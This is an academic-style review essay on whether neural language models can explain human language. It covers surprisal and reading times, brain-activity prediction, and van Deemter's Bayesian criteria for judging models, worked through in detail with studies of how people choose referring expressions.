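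*Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tests whether GPT-2 distinguishes possible from impossible languages by training it on several real languages and altered versions of each. If the learning curves for the versions of one language differ much less than the curves for different real languages, they can't explain why some kinds of language exist and others don't. The study concludes that the models fail to make the distinction. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) reports a plainer failure, in which GPT-2 had a slightly lower perplexity on an impossible version of Italian than on real Italian.

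Perplexity also depends on how each language's text divides into tokens, so comparisons between languages need care. But if the finding holds up, it is evidence against the networks as models of how people actually learn. It does not weaken the how-possibly explanation, because a network that can also learn shuffled English has still learned English.

Some linguists use such failures as evidence for innate grammar. Suzuki and Sugawara report that Ziv and colleagues used language models to stand in for a learner without linguistic biases, and found that the models often learned patterns unknown in any language more readily than natural ones. If a learner without such biases can learn these patterns easily, being inherently hard to learn can't be the reason no language has them. An innate bias might explain their absence, but so might the demands of communication, which play no part in predicting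 text. Johnsen used the same approach to argue the other side. Johnsen's models generally made judgments consistent with sentence structure, from which Johnsen inferred that prediction alone can be enough to learn such structure. This inference applies only to what is possible for a learner with a great deal of text.

### Training on as much language as a child hears

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about age 13, according to Suzuki and Sugawara, whereas standard language models train on thousands to hundreds of thousands of times as many. This difference counts against them on Cao and Yamins's behavioural test, because the models don't receive the same input as people.

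The BabyLM Challenge, a competition for researchers, limits training text to 100 million words or fewer to bring it closer to the amount of language a child receives. In the 2023 round, the best models scored comparably to people and to Llama 2, a much larger model, on measures such as grammatical knowledge. This is strong evidence that this amount of text contains enough information to learn a good deal of grammar, even for a learner with no built-in grammatical rules.

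These results are weaker evidence about how children learn language. Many of the top models went through their text hundreds or thousands of times. A model that reads 100 million words 1,000 times has processed 100 billion words, while a child hears most sentences once. Children also learn most of their grammar long before they are 13. At a steady rate, a child of five would have heard fewer than about 40 million words. Some teams tried methods inspired by human learning, such as combining text with other kinds of input, but these did not always help. Reliable gains from these methods would have been better evidence that the models were learning the way children do.

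### Surprising words and garden paths

Reading times can reveal differences in processing, just as timing the two Fibonacci programs would. Surprisal theory holds that people take longer to read a word the higher its surprisal, −log₂ of its probability in context. If "ended" has a probability of 1/64 in its context, its surprisal is 6 bits, because 2⁶ is 64. Language models supply the probabilities, so researchers can test the theory on large amounts of text. In *Across the Levels of Analysis*, Nair and Phillips (2026) accept that even simple models describe the general effect well, and cite studies that found it in many languages.

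Researchers still disagree about whether reading time depends on the logarithm of a word's probability or on the probability itself. Surprisal theory predicts the same delay when probability drops from 0.5 to 0.25 as when it drops from 0.02 to 0.01, because each drop adds one bit of surprisal. If the effect were linear, the first drop would cause 25 times as much delay as the second. Shain and colleagues found large-scale evidence for a logarithmic effect in 2024, but Brothers and Kuperberg had found a linear one in 2021.

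Garden-path sentences are a more serious problem for the theory. They lead readers to a wrong interpretation, which readers then have to give up. In "While the children watched the film ended", most readers first assume that the children watched the film, and are confused when they reach "ended". A comma after "watched" prevents this.

Surprisal can explain some of the confusion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who has reached "the film" gives the correct structure a probability of only 1/16. "Ended" has a probability of 1/64 in the correct structure and is impossible in the wrong one. The overall probability of "ended" is then 1/16 × 1/64 = 1/1,024, so its surprisal is 10 bits. With the comma, it would be 6 bits. If each bit adds 4 milliseconds to reading time in ordinary sentences, readers should take 16 milliseconds longer without the comma. If they instead took 100 milliseconds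 longer, the missing comma would have to add 25 bits for surprisal alone to explain the delay, and the reader would have to give the correct structure a probability of about 1 in 33 million.

Huang and colleagues compared language models' surprisal with human reading on a large scale in 2024. Suzuki and Sugawara report that surprisal systematically underpredicted how hard people find syntactic ambiguities. Readers may still predict upcoming words, but the result counts against the claim that a word is difficult only because it is improbable. Readers probably also need time to give up one sentence structure and build another.

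Better language models may not solve the problem, because improving a model's predictions of text can make it worse at predicting how people read. Resnik cites a 2023 paper by Oh and Schuler on why surprisal from larger models fits human reading times less well than surprisal from smaller ones. A large model is trained on far more text than any person reads, so it may assign high probability to words that people don't expect.

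Nair and Phillips describe other mismatches. Models' probabilities mix up whether a word is associated with the words around it and whether it fits the context. In "the policeman that the thief arrested", for example, "arrested" is associated with policemen and thieves, but the roles are reversed. Models don't adequately reproduce how people respond to such reversals. They also fail to match people on some linguistic illusions, sentences such as "More people have been to Paris than I have", which sound fine until one tries to say what they mean.

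In the 1960s, some psychologists tried to predict how hard a sentence is to process from the number of grammatical transformations needed to derive it. A few of their findings have lasted, but the theory is now a standard warning against explaining all difficulty by one general measure. Nair and Phillips fear the same for surprisal and want theories of the steps by which people process a word. They are hopeful about predictive coding, a theory of the brain in which higher levels predict the activity of lower ones and the differences drive further processing. In 2026, Ohams and colleagues applied such a model to ordinary reading and predicted the data about as well as language models of similar size. The model comes closer to what Kaplan and Craver require because its measures correspond to proposed cognitive processes. However, good predictions alone don't show that readers have those processes.

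### Predicting brain activity

The most direct evidence about mechanisms should come from the brain. In 2021, Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well the internal states of many language models predicted brain activity recorded while people processed language. They used recordings from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and electrocorticography, which uses electrodes placed on the surface of the brain. Suzuki and Sugawara report that transformers predicted a substantial share of the variation that any model could be expected to explain.

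Schrimpf and colleagues found that untrained transformers also had some success in predicting brain activity. This could mean that the design of a transformer already resembles the brain's language system in some useful way. But given the experiments in which random networks yielded convincing "features", it seems at least as likely that an untrained network carries information about which words are present and where they are, which may be enough to predict some brain activity.

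In 2024, Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same fMRI data and found support for the more mundane explanation. Simple variables such as sentence length and word position accounted for much of the models' success, and representations of syntax in context added little. This can happen if activity in some brain area rises steadily as a sentence goes on. Any model whose states change with word position will then predict the rise, even if it has learned nothing about grammar. To claim that a model captures more than word position, a researcher has to show that it still improves the prediction once position is accounted for.

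Both studies try to establish what actually happens in people, but neither provides a how-actually explanation. To pass Cao and Yamins's internal test, a model's layers would have to line up with the stages of language processing in the brain, and nobody knows those stages well enough. Vision researchers could check the order of a model's layers against a known sequence of brain areas. But a 2016 survey by Tremblay and Dick found that neuroscientists didn't even agree on the locations of Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the two regions most often associated with language. Later work by Blank and Fedorenko suggests that parts of Broca's area process language while other parts serve memory, calculation and attention.

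Futrell and Mahowald are more optimistic. They cite work by Ryu and Lewis that relates details of the transformer to theories of working memory in sentence processing. Psychologists can test specific parallels like this. To test the filler-gap mechanism, psychologists would need a way to disturb people's memory of the filler and a prediction of which sentences should then become harder. If people use the same mechanism as the model, disturbing it should affect questions and clefts in similar ways, but sentences without a gap much less.

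### Language models as instruments

Researchers can also use a language model to study people without assuming that it works like them. Resnik, who rejects language models as model systems, recommends them as tools. Giulianelli and colleagues had models generate many possible continuations of a text and used these to separate what readers anticipate from how they respond when the next word arrives. Hahn and colleagues used models' probabilities in a theory that combines expectation with the limits of memory. In such studies the explanation comes from the theory, and the model only supplies plausible text or probability estimates.

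Aina and colleagues used a network in this way to study pronouns. Their finding depends on whether the network's guesses are close enough to those of human readers, which researchers can check by asking people to guess the same hidden references. Larger models can fit reading times less well, so researchers who need to know what readers expect may do better with a small, old model than with the best one available.

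## How NLP models should be evaluated if explanation is the goal

NLP researchers usually argue for a new model by citing its score on a test set. Van Deemter would keep the scores, but he thinks researchers who want to explain language should also ask how plausible a model is, given everything else people know, and how simple it is. He takes these two criteria from the statistical version of Hempel's account.

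### Performance, indirect support and parsimony

Performance is how well a model's outputs match test data, human judgments or the needs of a task. Van Deemter treats it as one kind of direct support, alongside replications and tests on new kinds of data. Adapting a pretrained network to a new task also counts as a test on new kinds of data, but it changes the network, so researchers may no longer be testing the same model. Van Deemter suggests that they should perhaps judge the whole research programme a model belongs to.

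Indirect support comes from theory, common sense and earlier results. Suppose two programs write equally good references, but only one follows the order of steps that psychologists have found in speakers. That program has more indirect support as a model of speaking, but this doesn't matter to users who only want good text.

Van Deemter thinks NLP researchers often overlook this criterion, and links the oversight to base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how probable something was before the evidence. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but is also positive for 5% of healthy people, about 50 healthy people will test positive for every sick one. A positive result is therefore still probably a false alarm. Similarly, a good score is weak evidence for a model that was very implausible to begin with.

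The third criterion, parsimony, favours the simpler of two models if they are otherwise equal. Van Deemter argues that without it, a huge collection of isolated facts could count as highly explanatory. He also cites a warning from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, who thinks parsimony has had too much influence on string theory and sees no reason to expect nature to be simple.

### The derivation

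Let *M* be a model, *D* the data used to test it, and *X* everything else that people know. Researchers want the probability of the model given both, which Bayes' theorem breaks down as follows:

P(*M* | *D*, *X*) = P(*D* | *M*, *X*) × P(*M* | *X*) / P(*D* | *X*)

The first factor, called the likelihood, is how probable the model makes the data, and it corresponds to performance. The second, called the prior, is how probable the model was before anyone tested it, and it corresponds to indirect support. The denominator is the same for every model, so it makes no difference to a comparison. Here is an invented example:

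| Model | Likelihood | Prior | Likelihood × prior |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.016 |

Model A makes the data twice as probable as model B does, so a leaderboard would rank A first. But B was four times as plausible as A before the data were considered, so B is still twice as plausible afterwards.

Direct support can change this. If the data from a second, independent test are again twice as probable under A as under B, the two models become equally probable. After a third such test, A is favoured by two to one. A researcher who keeps finding that A predicts better should therefore eventually give up B, however well B agrees with current theory.

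Van Deemter identifies parsimony with P(*M*), the probability of the model before anyone considers information about the world. He describes it as a component of P(*M* | *X*), so it is not a separate factor in the formula. Adding a bonus for simplicity after estimating P(*M*) would count simplicity twice. To quantify P(*M*), he points to a proposal by Ray Solomonoff, in which researchers write all the models in the same code and give shorter ones a higher probability. In the simplest version, each additional bit halves the probability.

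Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a model is true, which is not quite the same as its explanatory value. "Speakers mention an object's colour 80% of the time" implies "Speakers sometimes mention an object's colour", so the second statement is at least as probable as the first, whatever the data, but it explains much less. The theorem is therefore useful for choosing between models that can't both be true, but researchers still have to ask whether the more probable one explains anything.

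### Putting numbers into the formula

The scores that NLP researchers report are rarely likelihoods. BLEU, for example, measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a version written by people. *Non-neural Models Matter* (Same, Chen and van Deemter, 2022) reports BLEU scores between 79 and 86 for six models that filled in references in newspaper articles. Yet the models got only 29% to 57% of the references right. The rest of each text was already supplied, so most of it was bound to match.

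Accuracy can even favour the wrong theory. Suppose speakers describe an object by its colour 80 times and by its size 20 times. A model that always predicts colour is right 80% of the time. A model that predicts colour with probability 0.8 and size with probability 0.2 is right only 68% of the time on average (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But the second model matches the speakers' proportions exactly, while the first implies that nobody mentions size, so its likelihood is zero.

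Problems like this are common because, as *Referential Choice* emphasises, there is often more than one acceptable way to refer to something. In an example from *Computational Models of Referring* (van Deemter, 2016), a speaker describes the same object in two completely different ways on two occasions. One program produces both descriptions, and another produces the first description twice. The usual measures average over all pairings, so both programs score 0.5.

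Real likelihoods would create a different difficulty, because they can outweigh the prior. Suppose one model makes each observed choice 1% more probable than its rival does, for example 0.505 instead of 0.5. If the choices are independent, this adds up to an advantage of about a trillion to one over the 2,781 references in the newspaper test set. A prior of four to one then makes no difference. Graf had a similar worry about description length, since a large collection of text can make a grammar's simplicity irrelevant. Indirect support matters more when models predict about equally well, or when researchers want to know what will happen with untested texts.

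Priors are especially hard to set for neural networks. Van Deemter's example is a BERT-based model that predicts which type of expression people use. Linguists think the choice depends on context, and BERT's designers built it to handle context, so he counts this as indirect support for the model. This seems weak, because it applies equally to any network that reads the surrounding text. He also mentions the argument that neural networks are plausible because the brain inspired them, but thinks this still needs rigorous investigation.

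It is also unclear which hypothesis the prior probability would apply to. Nobody believes that a network with exactly these billion weights truly describes English speakers. A more sensible hypothesis is that speakers rely on certain information, such as how recently someone was mentioned. But before researchers can count the network's performance as evidence for this hypothesis, they have to show that the network relies on the same information. Explaining a model can therefore help establish its value as an explanation of language, even though the two goals are different. The probes of Chen and colleagues are a start, but they show only what information a network encodes, not whether the network relies on it.

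### Which candle?

Van Deemter applies the three criteria to models of how people refer to things. In his first case, a speaker must pick out one object in a scene, such as a large green candle among other candles, and the question is which properties the speaker will mention.

One model comes from the Rational Speech Act (RSA) theory of Michael Frank and Noah Goodman, which treats speakers as rational. Van Deemter calls its application to this task RSA-REG, where REG stands for referring expression generation. Speakers should prefer properties that rule out many other objects. If |*p*| is the number of objects with property *p*, the probability of choosing *p* is

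(1/|*p*|) / Σ (1/|*q*|)

where the sum runs over all the properties *q* that the speaker could use. Suppose the scene contains a blue circle and a red circle, and the speaker means the blue one. "Blue" fits one object and "circle" fits two, so the probabilities are 1/1.5, or 0.67, for "blue" and 0.5/1.5, or 0.33, for "circle".

The other model, PRO (Probabilistic Referential Overspecification), comes from research on bounded rationality. Researchers in this tradition doubt that speakers routinely calculate how useful each property is. They think speakers habitually favour some properties, especially colour, and often mention more than they need to.

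In *Are we Bayesian referring expression generators?*, Gatt, van Gompel and colleagues compared the two models with the descriptions that Dutch and English speakers gave to a partner. Each scene had three objects. In some scenes only size identified the target, in others only colour did, and in the rest either was enough. The table shows the percentages for English speakers. Frank and Goodman's model chooses a single property, so it has no figure for "both".

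| Enough to identify the target | Description | Speakers | PRO | Frank and Goodman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Colour only | 3.3 | 0 | 33 |
| | Size only | 16.5 | 19 | 67 |
| | Both | 80.2 | 81 | – |
| Colour | Colour only | 91.9 | 92 | 67 |
| | Size only | 0 | 0 | 33 |
| | Both | 8.1 | 8 | – |
| Either | Colour only | 79.1 | 80 | 50 |
| | Size only | 3.7 | 2 | 50 |
| | Both | 17.2 | 18 | – |

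PRO calculates its probabilities from two parameters, a preference for colour, *x* = 0.8673, and an eagerness to say more than necessary, *y* = −0.0531. The speaker first picks a property that identifies the object alone. If both colour and size do, the speaker picks colour with probability *x* and size otherwise. The speaker may then add the other property, with probability *x* + *y* for colour and 1 − *x* + *y* for size. When only size is enough, the speaker starts with size and adds colour with probability 0.8673 − 0.0531, or about 0.81.

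The comparison was not entirely fair. Frank and Goodman had tested their model by asking people to bet on one of two given words, whereas these speakers could say as much as they liked. PRO's two numbers, *x* and *y*, were also chosen to fit these data, while Frank and Goodman's equation has no such numbers to adjust. The comparison in van Deemter's book deals with this second problem by setting *x* and *y* for each kind of scene using data from the other two kinds. PRO still easily beat its competitors, including the Bayesian model. In the three experiments in *Conceptualization in reference production* (2019), which used different combinations of size, colour, type and borders, PRO again fitted best among the models tested.

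RSA-REG is the simpler model, since it fits in two equations while PRO takes about a page of pseudocode. How much this should count depends on how one measures simplicity. In the scenes where either of two properties was enough to identify the object, 293 English descriptions mentioned just one of them, and 280 of these mentioned colour. If the descriptions are independent, PRO makes this split about 5 × 10⁶⁴ times as probable as Frank and Goodman's even odds do.

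The book uses the Bayesian Information Criterion, which combines the likelihood *L* with a penalty for the number *k* of adjustable values:

*k* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

A lower score is better, and *n* is the number of observations. PRO has two adjustable values, so with 293 observations the penalty divides its advantage by only 293. The simplest version of Solomonoff's rule also rewards simplicity, but it favors a different model on the same data. Under that rule, an advantage of 5 × 10⁶⁴ is worth about 215 bits, or 27 characters of ordinary computer text, and a page of pseudocode is far longer. If the page has 2,000 characters, PRO would need roughly 20,000 observations to catch up.

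On indirect support, van Deemter leans towards PRO because behavioural economists have found that limited time and memory force people to take shortcuts, though he acknowledges that the debate continues. He also cites experiments on reference, including the 2019 study, as consistent with this idea. But he has already used that study as evidence of PRO's performance. In Bayes' theorem, the same result can't belong to both *D* and *X*, so only evidence from outside the study should count as indirect support here.

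*When redundancy is useful* (2019) defends the idea that speakers are rational by explaining, within the RSA framework, why people systematically say more than they need to. A rational speaker might, for example, mention colour because it helps the listener find the object sooner, but Gatt and colleagues cite evidence that extra properties can slow listeners down. Van Deemter thinks the newer account could improve RSA-REG's performance, but left it out because nobody had yet assessed the resulting model. His comparison therefore counts only against one simple version of the theory that speakers are rational.

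PRO also doesn't explain why speakers prefer colour, because its *x* records only that they do. When the experimenters made the difference in size more obvious, the fitted model used size much more often, so the preference isn't a fixed property of speakers. PRO describes a sequence of steps, but the experiments compared only the resulting proportions, so another sequence that produced the same proportions would have fitted equally well.

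### Names and pronouns in running text

Van Deemter's second case is the biographer's choice between "she", "Marie Curie" and "the physicist". In the 2022 study, Same and colleagues compared rules, traditional machine learning and neural networks on this task. Their simplest program uses a pronoun if the text has already mentioned the person or thing and neither the current sentence nor the previous one mentions anything else that the pronoun could refer to. Otherwise it uses the name. A more elaborate model learns from features that linguists consider important, such as recency, grammatical role and whether something is alive.

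They used two collections. WebNLG consists of very short texts based on database entries, and 85% of its references are first mentions. The other collection has 582 *Wall Street Journal* articles that average 25 sentences each, and only 23% of its references are first mentions. The table shows how often three of the models produced the exact expression in the original text.

| Model | WebNLG, familiar subjects | WebNLG, mostly new subjects | Newspaper articles |
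| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two simple rules | 54.8% | 54.4% | 35.9% |
| Linguistic features | 63.0% | 50.3% | 56.6% |
| Best neural network | 71.6% | 34.9% | 35.6% |

The network beats the other models only when the texts are about people and things from its training data. Someone who had seen just the first column would have concluded that neural networks model reference best, which illustrates why van Deemter wants tests on new kinds of data. He writes in his article that all seven models in the study were tested on the newspaper texts, but only six were. The third neural network needed a profile of each person or thing, and there were none for the newspaper texts.

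The feature-based model had access to all the text before the blank, while the networks had only two sentences on either side. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A version of the feature-based model that also had all the earlier text, but lacked the features that require linguistic analysis, scored only 37.2%. Same and colleagues also chose two sentences because that length worked best of the five they tried with one of the networks.

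This study again shows how hard it is to rank models by simplicity. The rules are the simplest when measured by training data or computing power, since they need no training and run on an ordinary computer. But the networks are simpler in terms of outside help because, unlike the linguistic features, they don't need a program that analyses sentence structure.

A year later, Same, Chen and van Deemter (2023) got a different result. In *Models of reference production*, they returned to GREC, a set of competitions from about 15 years earlier in which programs chose references for the opening sections of Wikipedia articles. They rebuilt five feature-based entries and added two pretrained networks, BERT and RoBERTa. The models chose only whether to use a pronoun, a name or a description, not the exact words. On the newspaper articles, RoBERTa was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.2% for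 the best older model.

This removes the impression that neural networks are bad at this task, but it does not show that RoBERTa would beat the winner of the 2022 study, which was not among the five rebuilt models. Pretraining on large amounts of text may have given RoBERTa the knowledge about new people and things that the earlier networks lacked.

The ranking of the models also depended on the measure. In one of the Wikipedia collections, UDel, an older model, tied with RoBERTa for the highest accuracy, at 80.8%. Only 4% of the references were descriptions, and UDel got none of them right. On macro-averaged F1, which gives rare and common categories equal weight, UDel came last with 55.5, while RoBERTa scored 77.3. The accuracy rankings on the two Wikipedia collections were practically unrelated, although the texts came from the same source.

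Same and colleagues conclude that GREC is no longer a reliable test of how well models imitate human reference. In van Deemter's terms, they credit the pretrained networks with good performance and direct support. It is still an open question whether the networks have indirect support, which depends on whether their predictions agree with linguistic theory.

### When a program beats people

Scores can also depend on what the judges have to do. In the 2022 study, people rated short texts for clarity, grammar and fluency, and the ratings hardly distinguished the programs from each other or from human writers. In *Intrinsic Task-based Evaluation for Referring Expression Generation*, Chen, Same and van Deemter (2024) suspected that the raters had paid little attention to the references. They gave the same texts to 128 new participants, who also had to say whether certain expressions referred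 to the right thing and rewrite any they could improve.

The average clarity rating of the human texts fell from 5.8 to 5.2 out of 7, but the rating of the rule-based texts fell further, from 5.7 to 4.8. The human texts were now rated significantly higher than every program's texts. The models had not changed, so the earlier tie was at least partly a product of the evaluation.

On the question about reference, the rule-based program surprisingly did best. Its expressions succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 94.6% for the human writers, 94.1% for the feature-based model and about 81% for the two neural networks. This is because the rules mostly repeat the full name, which the evaluation automatically counted as successful. A company that wants to avoid misunderstandings might prefer this program, but it is a worse theory of how people write because it avoids the pronouns and descriptions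 that people use. Performance can therefore mean either usefulness or similarity to people, and only similarity to people is evidence about language.

Even the rewrites were partly about outdated facts, not just reference. British participants often changed "Elizabeth II" to "Charles III". Participants could therefore rewrite one program's texts less often just because those texts were about something that had not changed.

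### General-purpose models

Recent models that handle both pictures and text can produce descriptions that are far too long. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) describes training such models with a simulated listener that estimates where people look as they interpret a description. One version cut the average description from 15.4 words to 4.0, which is closer to human descriptions such as "pink shirt". Another improved people's success at finding the right object by up to 4.8 percentage points. But one variant did well with a machine listener and worse with human ones, so testing it only on another model would have overestimated how well it works with people.

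*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) compares people and language models on demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that". In one English condition, 95.5% of human responses were the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave that response 56% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 48% and DeepSeek V3.1 14%. Newer models may have closed this gap. But a general language score would not have revealed that these three models, which could all write fluent English, often chose differently from people where people almost always agreed.

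A language model can also be one part of a larger theory. In *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026) cite van Deemter and doubt that language models explain much by themselves. They use language models as components of explicit models of how people reason. In their model of reference, one language model generates descriptions of the target, and another evaluates which objects each description fits. Ordinary code then calculates the share of non-target objects that each description rules out.

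Suppose the target is a large green candle, and the other objects are a small green candle and a large red one. "The green candle" and "the large candle" each rule out one of the two other objects, so each scores 0.5. The program therefore requests more detail, gets "the large green candle", which scores 1, and stops. The procedure resembles the Incremental Algorithm, a program from 1995 that adds properties one at a time. Tsvilodub and colleagues don't consider that algorithm a strong candidate for what happens in people's heads, but they wanted a simple procedure to test their approach.

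They tested three such models on different tasks and checked the parts as well as the whole. High accuracy did not guarantee that every part worked. The language models were good at proposing alternatives, but when judging, they did better on intuitive questions than on theoretical ones. This usefully adds to van Deemter's criteria, because if a model gets the right answer even though one of its steps fails, its performance is poor evidence that people go through those steps.

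### What authors, journals and funders could report

In an appendix, van Deemter proposes guidelines for reporting a model's explanatory value. The last column of the table applies them to the feature-based model from the 2022 study.

| Part of the report | What authors should state | Possible entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background | The task, the type of model, the intended texts and the aim | Chooses references in English texts by traditional machine learning, to model writers' choices |
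| Performance | Evaluations, replications and tests on new kinds of data | 56.7% on WebNLG and 56.6% on newspaper articles |
| Indirect support | Whether theory, common sense or earlier results make the model plausible | Uses recency and grammatical role, which linguists think affect the choice |
| Parsimony | The number of rules, features or parameters, the amount of training data, and so on | Needs a program that analyses sentences, and about 20,000 training examples for newspapers |

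He wants journals to encourage authors to discuss these points, much as some journals already ask for a paragraph on limitations. The information could also go into model cards, which describe what a model is for and how its developers tested it. Funding agencies should ask applicants about the direct support, indirect support and parsimony of the models they plan to develop, the way many ask about economic impact. He leaves readers to decide which criteria matter in a given case, and doesn't want to combine them into a single score.

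The guidelines would take little effort to follow and would have made the comparisons above easier. But authors would be judging the plausibility of their own models, and most can find some theory that agrees with them. It would help if they also had to name a finding that counts against the model. Funders would need to be careful too, since demanding indirect support could favour orthodox ideas. Van Deemter himself mentions that physicists once distrusted forces acting at a distance and later accepted them.

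The guidelines also have no entry for how the model reaches its outputs, which is consistent with his distinction between explaining models and explaining language. But a claim of indirect support often depends on how the model reaches them. Researchers can't say that a neural model is consistent with linguists' account of recency unless they know whether it uses recency.

### Whether the test measures what its name promises

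Van Deemter's formula assumes that *D* is data about the phenomenon. Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and a benchmark can be invalid before anyone runs a model on it. WebNLG, for instance, classifies "United States" as a name but "the United States" as a description. A model that learns this mistake scores higher even though it describes English less accurately. Replicating the experiment on the same texts would confirm the higher score without exposing the mistake.

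Comparisons between systems and people can also be invalid. Tedeschi and colleagues found that for almost all the tasks in SuperGLUE, people and systems answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people answered only 100, or about 3% of the test set, and scored 89.0%. The best listed system scored 92.4% on the full set. With only 100 questions, the human score has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so the system's lead might not be real.

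The human figures also mean different things in different tasks. Some reflect a majority vote among several people and others an average of individual scores. Where researchers reported pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and poorly paid workers may not have tried very hard. Scoring higher than a particular group of workers under particular conditions does not show that a system understands language better than people do.

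None of van Deemter's three criteria deals with this directly. Testing on new kinds of data can expose an invalid benchmark only if the new data don't share its faults. Authors should explain why a high score on their test would be evidence of the ability they name, and what else could produce a high score. When the task is choosing references, they could ask several writers to fill the same blanks. If the writers often disagree, a model should be judged by how well it predicts the distribution of their choices rather than by whether it matches one of them.

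### Four separate statements

An evaluation is clearer if it separates the phenomenon, the model's score, the explanation of the model and the claim about language. The table does this for RoBERTa on the newspaper articles. The last two statements in the table are invented, since the 2023 study established neither.

| Statement | Example | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phenomenon | Journalists choose between pronouns, names and descriptions | Texts or experiments that show how people make the choice |
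| Score | RoBERTa picks the same form as the journalist 82.6% of the time | Replications, other measures and other kinds of text |
| Explanation of the model | RoBERTa relies on how recently the text mentioned someone | Interventions on the network, with an untrained network for comparison |
| Claim about language | Journalists rely on how recently they mentioned someone | Experiments in which writers face texts that differ only in recency |

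Each statement can be true while the next one is false. RoBERTa could reach its score without using recency. It could also use recency while journalists decide by what they think readers are paying attention to, which usually correlates with recency. To separate recency from attention, an experimenter could have writers continue texts in which someone was mentioned long ago but is still the centre of attention.

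Not every paper needs all four statements. A company that sells a writing assistant can report only the score if it has tested the assistant on the right kinds of text. A developer who wants to fix the assistant also needs the explanation of the model. A linguist can sometimes leave that explanation out, as Aina and colleagues did when they used a network only to measure predictability. The linguist then has to show that the measurements are accurate.
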